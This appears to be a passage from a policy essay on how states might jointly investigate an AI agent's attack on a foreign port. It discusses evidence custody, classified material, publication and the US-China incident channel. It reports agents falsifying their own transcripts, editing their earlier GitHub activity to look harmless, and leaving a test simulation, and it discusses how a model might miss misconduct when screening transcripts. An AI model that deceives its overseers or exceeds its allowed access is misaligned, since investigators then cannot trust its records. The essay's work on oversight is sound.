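A hash can show that a log has not changed since someone copied it, but not that the log was accurate. Some of OpenAI's agents put false entries in their own transcripts, and AISI's agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. Investigators should therefore compare a transcript with records the agent could not reach, such as the port's network logs or a telephone company's traffic data. AISI discovered its own incident through ordinary network monitoring rather than from anything the agent had written. The comparison needs skilled staff from both countries, and Y would have to reveal something about its defences.

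#### Models that the developer withdraws

After the incident, the developer might cut off access to the model, as OpenAI did, and investigators could not then run the most informative tests. For example, AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloading tools. If investigators repeated the port test with a clear ban on leaving the simulation and the agents still left, poor instructions would be a much weaker explanation.

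The NTSB takes custody of wreckage, and an inquiry could do something similar with a model. It could store an encrypted copy outside the developer's control and split the key into three parts, with any two needed to decrypt the copy. The developer, Y and a neutral body would each hold one part, so none of them could run the stored copy or block the tests alone. Unlike wreckage, the model could attack another port. Thieves would want the stored copy, and Y might too, so investigators should run it only on isolated machines with all the parties watching.

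#### Classified uses

X would probably refuse to show its secret instructions to someone Y had appointed. One possible compromise, based on the 9/11 Commission's arrangement, is for one neutral member to read the full file and tell the others whether it contradicts anything in the report. X would still have to list every document it withheld. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar rule for developers' decision records, under which a record's contents can be secret but its existence cannot.

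Y would then have to trust a summary, and X could delay the reader's clearance. The states should therefore agree on a reader in advance, and the report should record any delay by X in clearing that person.

#### Using the developer's model to read the evidence

There might be millions of transcripts, and the developer's own model might be the best tool for reading them. Checking a sample of its work by hand could still miss important evidence. Suppose the model marks ten million transcripts as harmless, and people read 300 of these at random and find no misconduct. They can be about 95 per cent confident that the model missed misconduct in fewer than 1 per cent of the ten million. But that could still be almost 100,000 transcripts, and one of them might contain the order to wipe the servers.

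Investigators could also hide known examples of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the model finds. This directly tests how often the model misses misconduct, but only the kinds investigators already know about. A second developer's model, run on the first company's premises, might catch some of the rest, though it would take more computing time.

### The text

X could classify parts of the report, the developer would ask for cuts to protect its trade secrets, and Y could publish whatever it already had. They might settle on a document full of technical lessons but with no account of what happened. Australia's rapid review came close to this for readers, since the public can read its recommendations but not the findings behind them.

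The founding agreement should have a neutral body publish the report, as the UN did in El Salvador, and release it to everyone at the same time, as the *Columbia* board did. Each party could attach a reply. If the members disagree about whether someone in X intended the damage, each should give a separate estimate and reasons. Otherwise the members might bargain over a phrase, as the Wuhan team seems to have done, and Y might base its response to X on that phrase.

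Full publication could expose other ports with the same flaw. The commission could hold back the technical steps until a fixed date, to give operators time to repair their systems. Some operators would miss the date, so the delay would not remove the risk.

### Follow-up

The developer would decide how to fix its tests, X would decide whether to change its agency's rules, and Y would decide whether to punish anyone. Y might do what Australia is planning, where a review suggested an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, and the government wants a regulator that can impose large penalties. Such a law could apply to the developer but probably not to X's agency, because courts generally cannot try another state for its official acts. The developer might then take all the blame for a task that the agency wrote.

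Russia's payment after the Dogger Bank shooting shows one way round this. X could compensate the port early without admitting anyone's guilt, then recover a share from the developer once the commission reports. Taxpayers in X would bear the cost until then. A quick payment might also tempt Y to drop the inquiry, so accepting the money should not end it.

Someone also has to check that the repairs work. AISI has promised live monitoring and tighter internet controls, and a developer in the port case would presumably do the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. On that view, the neutral members should return after about six months and watch the developer's staff try to stop a misbehaving agent. X and the developer would have to let them in again after the publicity had faded.

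### The US and China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and expected to convene by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if a model from its country is involved in a serious incident. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

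They also had not publicly defined "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model or a market crash. An overly broad definition would overload the channel, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Physical damage, or entry to critical infrastructure or government systems, might be a workable threshold.

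A warning sent through a channel like this does not establish what happened. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche's point that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so that claim alone would prove very little.

If the port were Chinese and the developer American, the American side could send the agents' transcripts, with secret passages removed, and China could compare them with the port's logs. China should send only some of its logs before it receives the transcripts. A genuine transcript should also match the logs China withheld, whereas a forger would have to guess what was in them. An attacker that kept its own record of everything it did could still give a false account of its motives for real actions, but a match would at least confirm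 what the agents did and when.

The two governments could try this without creating a joint commission. Each would need a named technical contact and a duty to copy records as soon as an alert arrived. Both would also need to promise to answer a short list of questions, such as which model took part, whether a person had directed it and whether it was still running. Neither government has announced anything that goes this far, but the channel would be a reasonable place to add it.

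### Would states accept such an inquiry?

One could object that no government would let foreigners examine its cyber agency. Russia vetoed a tribunal on flight MH17, China rejected a second phase of WHO's study, and North Korea never let the UN's investigators in. States have used the Hague procedure for joint inquiries only five times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely any time soon.

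The objection is probably right when a state has deliberately attacked another, or when the secret part of the test matters more to it than good relations. No set of rules would change that state's mind, so Y would have to investigate without its consent, as the North Korea commission did, using Y's own logs and any insiders willing to talk.

But in the port case X may be innocent of any attack, and since its word alone won't convince Y, it has a reason to accept an inquiry that could produce evidence Y would believe. Russia, too, had a strong reason to accept a commission in 1904, because it had admitted firing and the alternative was a serious crisis with Britain. As a precedent for inspections between enemies, Rosenbacke and colleagues point to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Checking missiles is simpler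 than reconstructing why an agent attacked a port, so the precedent shows only that rivals will accept some intrusion when each gets the same access in return.

The developer may also be easier to persuade than X, because it wants customers in Y and Y can make market access depend on cooperation. OpenAI sent a senior executive from the United States to apologise to Australia's parliament, and told a parliamentary committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting. Australia's planned regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. X could still forbid the developer to hand over secret material, but others would then see that X was obstructing the inquiry.

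The first agreement would most likely be between two friendly governments. Britain and Australia, for example, both have AI safety institutes, and both had incidents to explain in 2026. They could agree now on a list of neutral investigators and a duty to preserve records. A single government could also promise, without waiting for others to sign, to warn any country its tests had harmed and to keep the evidence.
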